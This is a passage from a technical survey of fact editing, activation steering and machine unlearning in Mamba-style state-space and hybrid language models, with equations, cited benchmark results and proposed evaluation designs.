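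$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_i &= \mathrm{softplus}(W_\Delta c_i + \beta) \\
B_i &= \Delta_i\, W_B c_i \\
Q_i &= (W_Q c_i)^{T} \\
A_i &= \exp(-\Delta_i\, e^{a})
\end{aligned}$$

for each channel, meaning each entry of the SSM's input $c_i$. The step size $\Delta_i$ is a single positive number per channel (softplus is a smooth function that never goes below zero). In the state update given earlier, $A_i$ is the decay, $B_i$ governs writing and $Q_i$, which most papers call $C$, governs reading. Each channel's state has 16 entries by default.

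| Parameters | Input that could serve as a key | What the output does |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$, $W_g$, $W_o$ | A vector with thousands of entries | Enters the SSM, scales its output or joins the residual stream |
| Convolution | Four successive values of one channel | Feeds the SSM |
| $W_B$, $W_Q$ | $c_i$ | Multiplies what the layer writes or reads |
| $W_\Delta$ | $c_i$ | Sets the strength of the write and, in an exponent, the decay |
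| $a$ | None | Sets the decay rate for every token |

The three projections are ordinary matrices, so the closed-form edit applies to them directly, and most naturally to $W_o$.

The convolution is a poor candidate for editing, even though Bau and colleagues successfully edited convolutions in image generators. Their keys had 512 numbers, whereas Mamba's convolution applies just four weights to each channel separately. Four numbers from one channel aren't enough to distinguish the Space Needle from other subjects, so any change would affect text of every kind.

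$W_B$ and $W_Q$ do receive a full key, so an editor could confine a change to one subject, but the editor has less control over the value. $W_B c_i$ has only 16 entries, and all the channels share them. Raising one entry makes every channel write more into the same slot of its state, in proportion to the channel's own input. By contrast, an edit to $W_o$ in Mamba-2.8b can set all 2,560 output entries separately.

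An edit to $W_\Delta$ would change both how strongly a channel writes the current token and how much of the earlier text it keeps. If a channel keeps 0.99 of its state when the step size is 1, raising the step size to 10 at the subject's last token makes the channel write that token ten times as strongly, but it also reduces the fraction of the earlier state it keeps from 0.99 to 0.90. This extra loss occurs only at tokens that match the key.

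### Why the decay is hard to edit

The decay parameter $a$ doesn't multiply an input, so it has no key. Changing it affects every token of every text, whatever the subject.

The effect also compounds with each token. A channel with a decay factor of 0.99 per token still holds 0.37 of a signal after 100 tokens, while one with a factor of 0.98 holds 0.13. If the answer depends on a subject mentioned 100 tokens earlier, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.98 removes almost two thirds of the channel's contribution.

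Storing the decay as a logarithm makes it less fragile than this suggests. With a step size of 1, going from 0.99 to 0.98 requires raising $a$ by about 0.70, so very small changes to $a$ do little. But the result is still not additive. Adding $\delta$ to $a$ multiplies the decay rate by $e^{\delta}$, so a channel that used to keep a fraction $r$ of a signal over some distance now keeps $r^{e^{\delta}}$. The same increase of 0.70 lowers the retained fraction from 0.90 to 0.82 after 10 tokens and from 0.37 to 0.13 after 100. An editor who chose $\delta$ to get one prompt right would therefore cause a different change on a longer prompt. (For small $\delta$ the loss is about $\delta\, r \ln(1/r)$, which is greatest where $r$ is 0.37.)

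Rounding can also cause errors here. The 16-bit format bfloat16 represents values just below 1 in steps of about 0.004, so it would round a factor of 0.99 to 0.988, leaving 0.31 of the signal after 100 tokens instead of 0.37. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses the same logarithmic form in another recurrent layer and computes it in 32-bit arithmetic to avoid losing precision as the decay accumulates.

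### Evidence from fine-tuning

Researchers have fine-tuned most of these parameters separately, usually to find out how few they need to train when adapting a model to a new task. In *MambaPEFT*, Yoshimura, Hayashi and Maeda (2024) did this with Vim-S, an image classifier of 25 million parameters built from Mamba layers. They measured accuracy on 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. They trained low-rank adapters for the larger matrices and trained the other parameters directly.

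| What they trained | Trainable parameters (thousands) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | 1,778 | 71.5 |
| $W_o$ | 2,663 | 71.1 |
| $W_g$ | 1,778 | 70.9 |
| Second factor of $W_\Delta$ | 2,442 | 69.3 |
| Convolution | 156 | 69.1 |
| $W_B$ | 2,417 | 66.1 |
| $W_Q$ | 2,417 | 65.6 |
| Decay $a$ | 598 | 64.4 |
| Final classifier only | 9 | 52.8 |
| All parameters | 25,450 | 47.1 |

Mamba stores $W_\Delta$ as a product of two thin matrices. The three projections gave the best results, with almost no difference between them, but ROME worked erratically on the gate $W_g$. Fine-tuning adjusts the gate over many examples and can find a change that works for most of them, while ROME computes its change from a few prompts about a single subject.

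Training the decay worked less well than training the convolution, even though the decay has almost four times as many trainable parameters. Gradient training accounts for the exponent, so the weak result can't come from applying a linear formula where it doesn't hold. Still, the scores in the table partly reflect how easily each set of parameters overfits 1,000 images, since training everything gave a lower score than training only the final classifier.

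The convolution did well in fine-tuning, but parameters that fine-tune well may not be good ones to edit. Adapting a model to a task means changing its behaviour on every input, and parameters without a distinctive key are well suited to that. An edit has to leave the model's behaviour unchanged on nearly every input. Neither this study nor the one by Galim and colleagues measured anything like specificity.

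Galim and colleagues found a similar ranking in language models. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, low-rank adapters scored 81.2 on Mamba's linear projections, 76.9 on the SSM parameters and 80.3 on both. Full fine-tuning scored 80.5. They conclude that adapting the SSM parameters adds nothing once the projections have adapters, but adapting both did better than adapting the projections alone on two other tasks. It raised the BLEU score (overlap with reference text) from 49.5 to 52.2 on DART, a text-generation task, and accuracy from 87.0 to 89.8 per cent on CelebA, a set of face images converted to text, though those runs also had more trainable parameters.

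Part of the explanation is that an input projection can stand in for several SSM parameters. Suppose a layer has one projection $W_1$ that feeds the maps for $B$, $Q$ and the step size, and another that supplies the signal itself. Stack the three maps into one matrix $M$. To imitate a model with different maps $M^*$ and a different projection $W_1^*$, one needs a new projection $\widehat{W}$ that satisfies

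$$M \widehat{W} = M^* W_1^*.$$

$M$ has far fewer rows than columns, so a solution exists as long as its rows are independent. Galim and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified layer. A real Mamba block instead uses one projection for both purposes and follows it with a convolution and a nonlinear function. The decay $a$ is the exception, because no choice of $\widehat{W}$ changes it. This suggests that an editor loses little by leaving $W_B$, $W_Q$ and $W_\Delta$ unchanged, since a change to $W_a$ already affects all three.

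Galim and colleagues developed Sparse Dimension Tuning to train the decay as well. A short warm-up trains all the SSM parameters. The method then freezes the 99 per cent of channels whose decay changed least, and trains the decay, $W_B$ and $W_Q$ in the rest. With standard adapters on the projections, it scored 81.1 on GLUE and 84.5 per cent on Spider, a test of writing database queries. Adapters on the SSM parameters scored 80.8 and 83.5 per cent. With another type of adapter, the method lowered the GLUE score from 80.1 to 78.2. So the gains from tuning the decay are small and don't always appear.

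Yoshimura and colleagues' Additional-scan instead adds a few new entries to each channel's state, along with new decay values and new rows of $W_B$ and $W_Q$, and trains only the new parameters. Each entry of the state evolves independently, so the new ones can't affect the old. An editing method could in principle use the same property by adding an entry that the model writes to only when the subject's key appears. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be close to the methods that store corrections in extra modules.

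Additional-scan has had mixed results. On eight commonsense tasks with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, it averaged 53.5 per cent, compared with 52.6 for adapters on the input projection and 53.0 for full fine-tuning. On GLUE, Galim and colleagues measured 62.4, the lowest score of any method they tried on Mamba. Yoshimura and colleagues, who had 170,000 training examples for the commonsense tasks, suspect that the method needs a lot of data. The starting values of the new decay parameters also mattered. On six image tasks, Mamba's usual initialisation gave 57.4 per cent, copying neighbouring values gave 61.5, and two simple constants did about as well as copying.

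### Slow channels and fast channels

The knock-out experiments described earlier suggest that an edit to the SSM would matter mainly in channels with slow decay, which carried nearly all the subject's information to the last token. Endy and colleagues ranked the channels by the decay stored in their weights and found that this pattern was specific to the subject. When they blocked the last token from receiving information from the relation's tokens, the first token or itself, knocking out the slow channels had much the same effect as knocking out the fast ones. The results were the same in smaller versions of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

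One proposal is to train only the slow channels when adapting a model, but this hasn't been tested. The closest experiment is Sparse Dimension Tuning, which chooses channels by how much their decay changes during warm-up, and these may not be the slow ones.

Ranking channels by their weights is also only approximate. The weights fix only $\bar{A} = \exp(-e^{a})$, and the fraction of its state that a channel keeps at each token also depends on the step size. A channel with $\bar{A} = 0.99$ and a step size of 10 keeps 0.90 of its state, while one with $\bar{A} = 0.95$ and a step size of 0.1 keeps 0.995. The first channel would forget faster, even though ranking by weights would list it as slower. Endy and colleagues could check this by ranking channels by their actual decay on each prompt.

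If the slow channels do carry the subject, changing their decay is risky. These channels hold information from across the text, so a change made for one fact would alter how the model retains everything else.

### A memory that the model edits itself

Some recurrent layers perform a rank-one edit at every token, on their state instead of their weights. In these layers the state is a matrix $S$. The layer computes a key $k$ of unit length, a value $v$ and a strength $b$ between 0 and 1 from the current token, and updates the state by the delta rule:

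$$S_{\text{new}} = S + b\,(v - Sk)\,k^{T}.$$

This is the same formula as the rank-one edit from the first section. If $S$ takes the place of $W$ and the key covariance $C$ is the identity, that edit becomes

$$D = \frac{(v - Sk)\,k^{T}}{k^{T}k} = (v - Sk)\,k^{T},$$

because $k$ has unit length. With $b = 1$ the delta rule adds exactly this $D$. With a smaller $b$ it adds a fraction of it.

The earlier 2×2 example also works here if the key is scaled to unit length. Let $S$ be the identity, $k = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (3, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The update has first row $(1, 1)$ and second row zero, the same as the earlier edit without a covariance, and the new state returns $v$ for $k$. With $b = 0.5$ it returns $(2, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the old value and the new one. Mamba-2 shrinks the old state by a decay factor and adds $vk^{T}$ without first subtracting the value stored under $k$.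 If the decay factor were 1, the state would return $(4, 2)/\sqrt{2}$, the sum of the old and new values.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the delta rule as one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Sk - v\rVert^2$, taken while the model reads. The rule also has a specificity problem. In the example, the key $(1, 0)$ returned $(1, 0)$ before the update and returns $(2, 0)$ afterwards, because it overlaps with $k$. ROME reduces such side effects with covariance statistics collected from Wikipedia, which the delta rule lacks.

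Gated DeltaNet-2, the layer the paper proposes, replaces $b$ with two sets of gates. One set determines which entries of the key the layer uses to look up the content it erases, and the other determines which entries of the new value it writes. The layer still writes in the direction $k$, so the gates don't do what the covariance does in ROME. In tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, it did better overall than Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and the original Gated DeltaNet, which some recent hybrid models use. Its advantage was clearest at retrieving one of several similar items from a long text, where one would expect interference between stored keys to hurt most.

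A delta-rule update to $S$ resembles a weight edit, but it lasts only until the input ends, when the network discards $S$. To make a correction last, an editor would have to change the matrices that compute $k$, $v$ and $b$ from each token, or the output projection that follows.

Two fine-tuning methods fall between these cases by training a change to the state and saving it with the model. Prefix-tuning places trained vectors before the input of each layer. Galim and colleagues prove that in an SSM this can only set the initial state. Prefix-tuning scored only 68.6 on GLUE, probably because the initial state fades as the model processes the input. *State-offset Tuning* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the state directly at every token and reports more effective adaptation. The offset persists across inputs as a weight edit does, but it is fixed and has no key, so it isn't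 a way to correct a single fact.

### Steering the state

Experiments that change the state by hand can show whether it controls the model's answers. They change activations, not weights.

Paulo and colleagues steered chat-tuned versions of Mamba-2.8b and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-v5. They averaged the difference in a model's internal vectors between paired multiple-choice prompts, one with the answer that shows a behaviour and one with the opposite answer. Adding that average to Mamba's residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 for a transformer of similar size. Adding a vector computed in the same way to the recurrent state also steered behaviour. Combining the two had slightly more effect than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that changing the residual stream already alters the state, so the second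 change has less effect.

A state vector can be added once instead of at every token. Paulo and colleagues added one for "use French" before RWKV began to answer, and the model wrote its story about dogs in French. The recurrence carried the change forward, but only within that response.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tested whether changing a model's recurrent state can alter an intermediate fact it uses to reach an answer. They first estimated, for each word, the direction in the recurrent state or the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. These directions let them read concepts that the text never names. When a prompt asked about the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state of one Mamba-2 block from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt, but disappeared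 from the residual stream for part of that stretch.

They then replaced one concept with another. If $u$ and $w$ are unit vectors for the old and new concepts and $x$ is the current state or residual vector, their main edit is

$$x \leftarrow x + |x^{T}u|\,(w - u).$$

The absolute value keeps the edit pointed towards the new concept. An older version uses $x^{T}u$ itself, so it pushes away from the new concept when $x^{T}u$ is negative. A third edit swaps the amounts of the two concepts in $x$. In the hardest test, replacing Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name should make the model answer "Isaac". The table shows how many of 90 such questions the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 answered as requested.

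| Edit | Residual stream only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the absolute value | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Without it | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Exchange | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The unedited model gave the requested answer once, and so did each of three runs that changed the state by the same amount in random directions. Changing the state alone can therefore redirect a chain of reasoning, although it did so in fewer than a fifth of cases. The unedited model answered only 27 of the original questions correctly, which limits how well any edit could do.

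Adding a change to the residual stream removed all 16 of the main edit's successes. The older version shows no such conflict, so the interference depends on the edit and is not a general property of Mamba-3. Wang and Reid didn't match the sizes of the edits, so the combined change may have been too strong. They also found that the main edit often made models output the new concept itself, for example "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

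In Mamba-2, intermediate concepts were easier to read from the state than from the residual stream on all six kinds of task, but with the main editing method they were harder to control through the state. Edits to the state produced only 2 of the 90 requested answers, compared with 12 for edits to the residual stream.

These results matter for weight editing mainly when an edit would change several matrices. Changes to $W_a$ and $W_o$ both affect the states of later blocks, so computing them separately could make the combined change too large. Recomputing the keys and the remaining error after each layer, as MEMIT does, would be a sensible precaution, but no one appears to have edited both matrices together.

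## Unlearning in state-space models

Most unlearning methods require less of a network than ROME does, so they ought to carry over to Mamba more easily than fact editing did, but there is much less evidence on unlearning. Nobody seems to have published TOFU, RWKU or WMDP results for Mamba, RWKV or any other recurrent language model, or an unlearning test on an image model built from Mamba layers. It is less clear whether such tests exist for recommender systems. Researchers usually test new methods only on transformers. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026), for example, reports TOFU results for Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B, and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) uses two Llama models and Phi-3. The one direct test of unlearning on a Mamba model involves forecasts of vegetation and temperature.

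### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent and NPO need only a loss that one can differentiate. Mamba predicts the next token, so NPO can use the same probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ as in a transformer. (Masked diffusion models are a harder case, and *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a separate objective for them.)

Moving from transformers to Mamba changes which weights to train. Transformer recipes often attach low-rank adapters to the attention and MLP matrices. In Mamba, the natural places for adapters are $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$, with the decay parameter frozen because it affects every text. The fine-tuning results of Galim and colleagues suggest that this restriction would reduce performance only slightly.

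Mamba has no obvious protection against the collapse that gradient ascent causes in transformers. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), gradient ascent raised Llama-3.1's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.48 to over 1,000. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*. They measured the angle between the gradients of the loss on the forget set and on the retain set, and found that the two pointed partly the same way in every setting, slightly when the forget set was a whole class of images and strongly on TOFU. A step that raises the loss on the forget set therefore tends to raise it on the retain set too.

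Their remedy removes the shared part of the forget gradient:

$$q = g_f - \frac{g_f^{T} g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

To first order, a step along $q$ leaves the retain loss unchanged. It raises the forget loss by $\sin\theta$ times as much as an equally long step along $g_f$, so if $\cos\theta$ is 0.6, the increase is 80 per cent as large. The calculation needs only two gradients and would work on Mamba without modification. Computing the angle separately for $W_o$, $W_B$, the decay and other parameters could also show which of them can change with the least damage. This would take little compute, but nobody seems to have done it.

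Editing methods can also be used for unlearning, and MEMIT has a Mamba version. *ZeroUnlearn* reports that MEMIT lowered Llama-3.1's score for unwanted knowledge on MQuAKE, a question-answering benchmark, from 64.9 to 29.9 without raising perplexity. AlphaEdit did about as well, while ROME hardly changed the score. But Holmov and colleagues recovered many original answers after such edits, so a lower score doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone.

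### Task-vector negation

Task-vector negation needs a fine-tuned copy that started from the same weights as the model, so that one can be subtracted from the other entry by entry. *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning* (2025) refines this method by computing the vector from an earlier checkpoint and subtracting it from the final model. It reports results at least as good as those of NPO and RMU.

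Subtracting a fine-tuned copy's task vector works for Mamba's projections as it does for a transformer's matrices. The decay needs different treatment because Mamba stores it as a logarithm, so if fine-tuning doubles a channel's decay rate, subtraction halves it. In a channel that keeps 0.99 of its state per token, halving the rate raises the amount retained over 300 tokens by almost four times as much as doubling the rate lowers it. A Mamba implementation should therefore freeze the decay while fine-tuning the copy. Removing the decay from the vector afterwards would work less well, because the other weights would have adapted to a decay that the final model doesn't have.

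### RMU without an MLP

RMU redirects the activations of one layer by training a selected set of matrices. For WMDP, Cai and colleagues redirect the activations of layer 7 of a transformer and train only the output projections of the MLPs in layers 5 to 7. Pure Mamba has no MLPs, so the closest substitute for these projections is $W_o$, which also writes to the residual stream. The activation to redirect would be the residual vector after a chosen block.

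The choice of block is less obvious. Layer 7 is about a fifth of the way through a 32-layer transformer, which corresponds to block 14 of the 64 in Mamba-2.8b. A first attempt might redirect the output of block 14 and train $W_o$ in blocks 9 to 14. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) instead uses causal tracing to choose the layers for unlearning in OLMo, and the same could be done in Mamba. Sen Sharma and colleagues' tracing suggests intervening before block 43. However, tracing was only a rough guide to where to edit, and Endy and colleagues found that some patterns differ between Mamba models, so the search has to be repeated for each model.

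RMU could also make Mamba lose earlier context. The noise that later blocks receive on forget-set text would affect their step sizes, and, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, a large step size nearly resets the recurrent state. A passage on virology in the middle of a long document might therefore erase what the state held from earlier pages. This is less of a concern in transformers, which can still attend to those pages directly. RMU's usual retain loss wouldn't penalise this loss of context, since it uses texts without any forget-set material. Adding documents that mix both kinds of text, and penalising changes on the harmless parts, might help.

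### Influence functions and the state parameters

An influence function estimates how the trained weights would differ if training had left out certain examples. To first order, the difference is proportional to $H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on those examples and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the training loss. $H$ has a row for every weight, so inverting it directly is out of the question. For a linear layer with input $u$ and error signal $\delta$, a common approximation is

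$$H \approx \mathbb{E}[uu^{T}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{T}],$$

where $\otimes$ here is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. One then has to invert only the small matrices. The first of them is the same statistic as ROME's key covariance.

This approximation suits Mamba's projections, but the decay has no input vector, so its gradient has to come from the recurrence. Take one channel with a constant decay factor $r$, and let $w_s$ be what it writes to its state at token $s$. Then

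$$h_T = \sum_{s \le T} r^{T-s} w_s, \qquad \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial r} = \sum_{s < T} (T-s)\, r^{T-s-1} w_s.$$

With $r = 0.91$, the weight on $w_s$ is greatest about 11 tokens back, where it is 4.3 times the weight on the token just before the current one. An influence estimate for the decay therefore depends on a long stretch of the input.

*State-Space Unlearning for Non-Stationary Bias in Land Surface Forecasting* (Pal, 2026) gives a formula of this kind for Mamba's state matrices. The printed formula includes the powers of the decay but omits $w_s$, so it could give the decay a nonzero gradient even if the state were empty. It also treats the decay as constant, although in Mamba it varies with the input. The experiments may not be affected by these errors, since automatic differentiation would compute the correct gradient without the formula.

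Estimating curvature in Mamba appears feasible. *Training Mamba Architectures With Approximate Second-Order Methods* used two optimizers that rely on curvature. On DNA sequences, both matched Adam, the standard optimizer, with up to about 30 per cent less training time. However, an influence function needs a more accurate estimate than an optimizer, which can correct errors at its next step.

### Removing a false signal from land-surface forecasts

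Pal's study is the one direct test of unlearning on a Mamba model. The model, which Pal says has 47.3 million parameters, forecasts vegetation, surface temperature and crop growth from satellite and weather records. If a record contains a temporary error, such as two years of readings that are too warm because of a faulty sensor, the model's forecasts can keep reproducing the error after its cause has ended. Unlearning should make the model behave as if it had never seen the affected data.

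Pal added false signals to three datasets. One signal raised the vegetation index at 500 dry locations for 24 months, imitating unrecorded irrigation. Another raised surface temperatures across part of Central Europe by about 3.8 K for two years. The third labelled 2,000 pixels of grassland as cropland for six months.

The method receives the start and end dates of the false signal. It scores each time step using influence functions, selects the steps with high scores, and runs gradient ascent on them while continuing ordinary training on clean data. If an update would change the model's predictions by a KL divergence of more than 0.05, the method halves the update until the change is within that limit. A further penalty keeps the results for neighbouring locations similar.

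| Dataset | Error before | Error after unlearning | Error after retraining | Excess error removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 0.0681 | 0.0412 | 0.0398 | 82.1 |
| Temperature (K) | 2.97 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 85.9 |
| Crops | 0.0543 | 0.0379 | 0.0371 | 77.3 |

The errors cover all locations. The last column covers only the affected locations after the false signal ended, and gives the share of the gap between the original and retrained models that unlearning closed. On the temperature data, Pal also ran a membership test, which predicts whether particular data were used in training. It scored 0.84 on the original model, 0.53 after unlearning and 0.51 after retraining, where 0.50 is chance. Unlearning took 5.6 GPU-hours and retraining 47.3.

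General-purpose methods did almost as well as Pal's method. SalUn, which updates only the weights with large gradients, removed 81.4 per cent of the excess error on the vegetation data, and SEMU, which restricts updates to the main directions of the gradient, removed 81.7 per cent. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs of Pal's method. On the crop data, SEMU removed slightly more than Pal's method. Plain gradient ascent removed 74.1 per cent on the vegetation data but left the error on clean data 15.8 per cent above the retrained model's, compared with 3.5 per cent for Pal's method. The study is therefore stronger evidence that gradient methods with restricted updates work on Mamba than that Mamba needs a specialised method.

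The curvature estimate helped Pal's method, which removed 82.1 per cent of the excess error with the estimate and 75.1 per cent when a simple comparison of gradients replaced it. Pal says that the false signal becomes part of the state matrices, but the method can change all the weights, so its success doesn't show where the signal was stored. A direct test would be to freeze the state parameters and check whether unlearning still works.

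Pal also derives an upper limit on how much worse the unlearned model can be than a retrained one. One of its terms is

$$\frac{L\,\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}}{1-\rho},$$

where $L$ measures the encoder's sensitivity to its input, $\delta_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the permitted change in predictions and $\rho$ is the slowest decay factor. With the measured values, this is $18.3 \times 0.05 / 0.09$, or about 10.2 K. The retrained model's entire error is only 1.19 K, and the unlearned model was just 0.05 K worse. Pal accordingly calls the bound vacuous, at about 200 times the observed gap. Slow decay is part of the reason, because the bound assumes that errors accumulate in the state for as long as it can hold them.

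The bound correctly predicts that unlearning gets harder the longer the false signal lasts. The method removed 96 per cent of the excess error when the signal lasted six months and 71 per cent when it lasted 36. The bound also predicts that the difficulty should level off after about 24 months, but there was no sign of this.

Pal's one test on a real error used the 2010 recalibration of a European weather satellite's sensor. The method removed 79.3 per cent of the excess error, with software estimating the affected dates and locations. Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. The listed layer sizes imply about 3 million parameters, but the reported count is 47.3 million. One full run on the temperature data took 47.3 GPU-hours, so the reported total of 320 also seems too low for a study that trained 64 extra models per dataset for the membership tests. The results need independent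 replication before readers can rely on them much.

### Replaying the training run

Replay requires no theory of where a network stores knowledge, but it does require records made during training. The system in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rate and the optimizer steps. During replay, a dummy sequence with zero weight in the loss replaces each deleted example, so the remaining examples keep their original positions.

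Abdullah X compared the results with a separate run of the same procedure, and both the weights and the optimizer state matched bit for bit. This held for Pythia 160M with four deletion patterns, for all 2,775,208,960 values in Pythia 2.8B after removing 5 per cent of the examples, and for Llama 3.2 1B after removing 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples.

Exactness here is relative to one way of retraining without the forget set. When Abdullah X used either of two other ways, dropping the deleted examples from their batches or packing the remaining ones into new batches, Pythia 160M ended up with different weights. The two matching runs shared most of their code, so comparing them couldn't reveal an error common to both. All the experiments continued training existing models on a single GPU, so they don't show that replay would work for the original pretraining of a large model.

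If training will continue after unlearning, it matters that the optimizer's memory, as well as the weights, matches that of a run without the deleted data. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, studied this on simple convex problems with an optimizer that stores information about recent curvature. Correcting only the weights or only the memory left a lasting difference from such a run. Replaying a long enough stretch of training removed the difference almost entirely.

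The main cost of replay is computing time. If $m$ deleted examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1},$$

even with a checkpoint just before the first of them. One example means repeating half the run on average, and 20 examples mean repeating 95 per cent. For Pythia 2.8B, replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. The log itself is small, at 4.1 MB compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint, but the system has to keep eligible checkpoints as well.

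For Mamba, the log could stay the same, but the GPU code for the recurrence would have to add numbers in a fixed order, since a different order can change the rounding. When a training sequence contains several documents, the replay has to replace the deleted document's tokens or reset the recurrent state before the next document. Otherwise, the deleted content can remain in the state even if the loss on that document is set to zero.

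### What a fair test would include

A good first test would run TOFU on Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, the pair that Sen Sharma and colleagues compared. Each architecture would need its own reference model, fine-tuned with the same settings as the model used for unlearning. Researchers would also need to check that this second model had learned about TOFU's fictitious authors before unlearning began.

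Abdullah X's results show how misleading an unmatched reference can be. TOFU's standard reference model came from a different training run, and Abdullah X had not measured how much the Llama model had learned about the authors before deletion. Forget quality, where higher is better, was $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ for the original Llama model and $3.9 \times 10^{-8}$ after exact deletion, so by this measure exact deletion achieved nothing.

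WMDP is informative only if the model scores well above chance before unlearning, so the larger Falcon-Mamba may be a better candidate than Mamba-2.8b. For comparison, *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* reports that a transformer's average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.6 to 35.1 per cent, while the model kept at least 95 per cent of its MMLU score.

Testing a model only with questions can miss knowledge that remains inside the network. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) looks for such knowledge in image classifiers by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on their internal features. Probes could often recognise the forgotten classes even in models retrained without those classes, because pretraining on ImageNet had already produced features that separate them. A successful probe therefore counts against an unlearning method only if it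 does better on the unlearned model than on the retrained one. In Mamba, one should probe the recurrent state as well as the residual stream, since Wang and Reid found concepts in the state that had disappeared from the stream.

Relearning is another check, as it is for concepts erased from image models. One would fine-tune both the unlearned model and the retrained reference on a few of the forgotten facts, then compare how quickly each begins to get the remaining ones right. For passages that a model can recite word for word, it would help to know how much Mamba memorises before any unlearning. *Training Data Memorization & Performance for Large Language Model Architectures* (McGrath, 2024) compares Mamba's memorisation with Pythia's.

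TOFU's questions are too short to test whether unlearning has damaged the recurrent state's ability to hold information. To test this, one could place a name or number early in a long text and ask for it at the end, with and without forget-set material in between. The original model needs the same test, because Mamba already loses some of its input. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* tried to reconstruct sequences of 4 to 256 tokens from the states of Mamba models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that mathematical tokens were among those lost most often. Scores should therefore be separate for names, numbers and ordinary words, so that losses already present in the original model aren't mistaken for effects of unlearning.

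## Hybrid models that mix attention and recurrence

A hybrid language model combines attention layers with recurrent ones. Attention can look up any earlier token exactly, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the length of the text. A recurrent layer has a state of fixed size, which reduces computation but loses detail. *Jamba* (2024), an account of an early large hybrid, reports that a pure Mamba model struggled to learn a task from examples in the prompt, while a mixture of Mamba and attention learned from them much as a transformer does. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, reviewed 59 records of model releases and found that developers increasingly mix different kinds of layers in one model.

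Nobody seems to have published a fact edit or an unlearning test on any hybrid. The evidence on whether either would work is indirect, coming from the layouts of these models, experiments on facts given in a prompt, and edits to small models that reuse their weights.

### Where each layout writes to the residual stream

Jamba and Qwen3.5 interleave attention layers with recurrent layers. Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Qwen3.5 has one for every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a delta-rule layer whose state also decays. Falcon-H1 runs attention and an SSM in parallel on the same input in every layer. Zamba is mostly Mamba layers, but at regular intervals it runs a block of attention and MLP, using the same weights each time.

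| Model | Output projections that write to the stream | Most direct target for ROME or MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba | Mamba, attention, and MLP or expert layers | MLPs in the layers without experts |
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet, attention and MLP | MLPs |
| Falcon-H1 | Attention and SSM together, then MLP | MLPs |
| Zamba | Mamba; the shared block feeds the next Mamba layer instead of the stream | $W_o$ in the Mamba layers |

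Unlike pure Mamba, most hybrids have an MLP in every layer. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) describes the usual design, which keeps Llama's layout and MLPs but replaces self-attention with the recurrent layer. ROME's formula and RMU's usual recipe both apply to those MLPs without changes.

It is unclear whether a hybrid recalls its facts in the MLPs. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained 17 models from scratch and found that MLPs improved a hybrid only if both the Mamba and the attention layers had them. Adding MLPs to only one kind of layer made the model worse, especially when that kind was Mamba. They guess that Mamba's last projection already works much like an MLP, citing Sen Sharma and colleagues. If so, a hybrid could store a fact in either the MLPs or that projection.

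The recurrent layer's own output projection is a reasonable second choice. In the version of Gated DeltaNet that newer Qwen models use, the layer's output is

$$o_t = W_o\,[\sigma(W_z x_t) \otimes \mathrm{RMSNorm}(y_t)],$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is what the layer reads from its state and $\sigma$ squeezes the gate to between 0 and 1. The key for $W_o$ is the whole product in brackets. Gemma-2 applies a norm after its output projection, which distorts an edited value, but here the norm comes before it and the value passes through unchanged.

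Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps the three-to-one pattern but alters the residual stream. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen Team (2026) widened the stream to four branches and added a gate on what each sublayer reads. Benchmark scores rose clearly when the model computed its read and write weights from the current contents of the stream. This dependence on the input weakens assumption 1 for an editor. Suppose a sublayer's output enters one branch with weight 1 on the edit's own prompt and 0.5 on a rewording. The rewording then receives only half of the planned change, so the search for the value would have to cover varied prompts.

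The same model has an extra table, with 51 billion parameters, of vectors for short sequences of tokens. Many names are short sequences of tokens. Some knowledge about a subject might enter the stream from this table, and an edit to the MLPs would then have to override it. (The model also routes tokens among experts, which raises problems of its own.)

### What a hybrid remembers from its prompt

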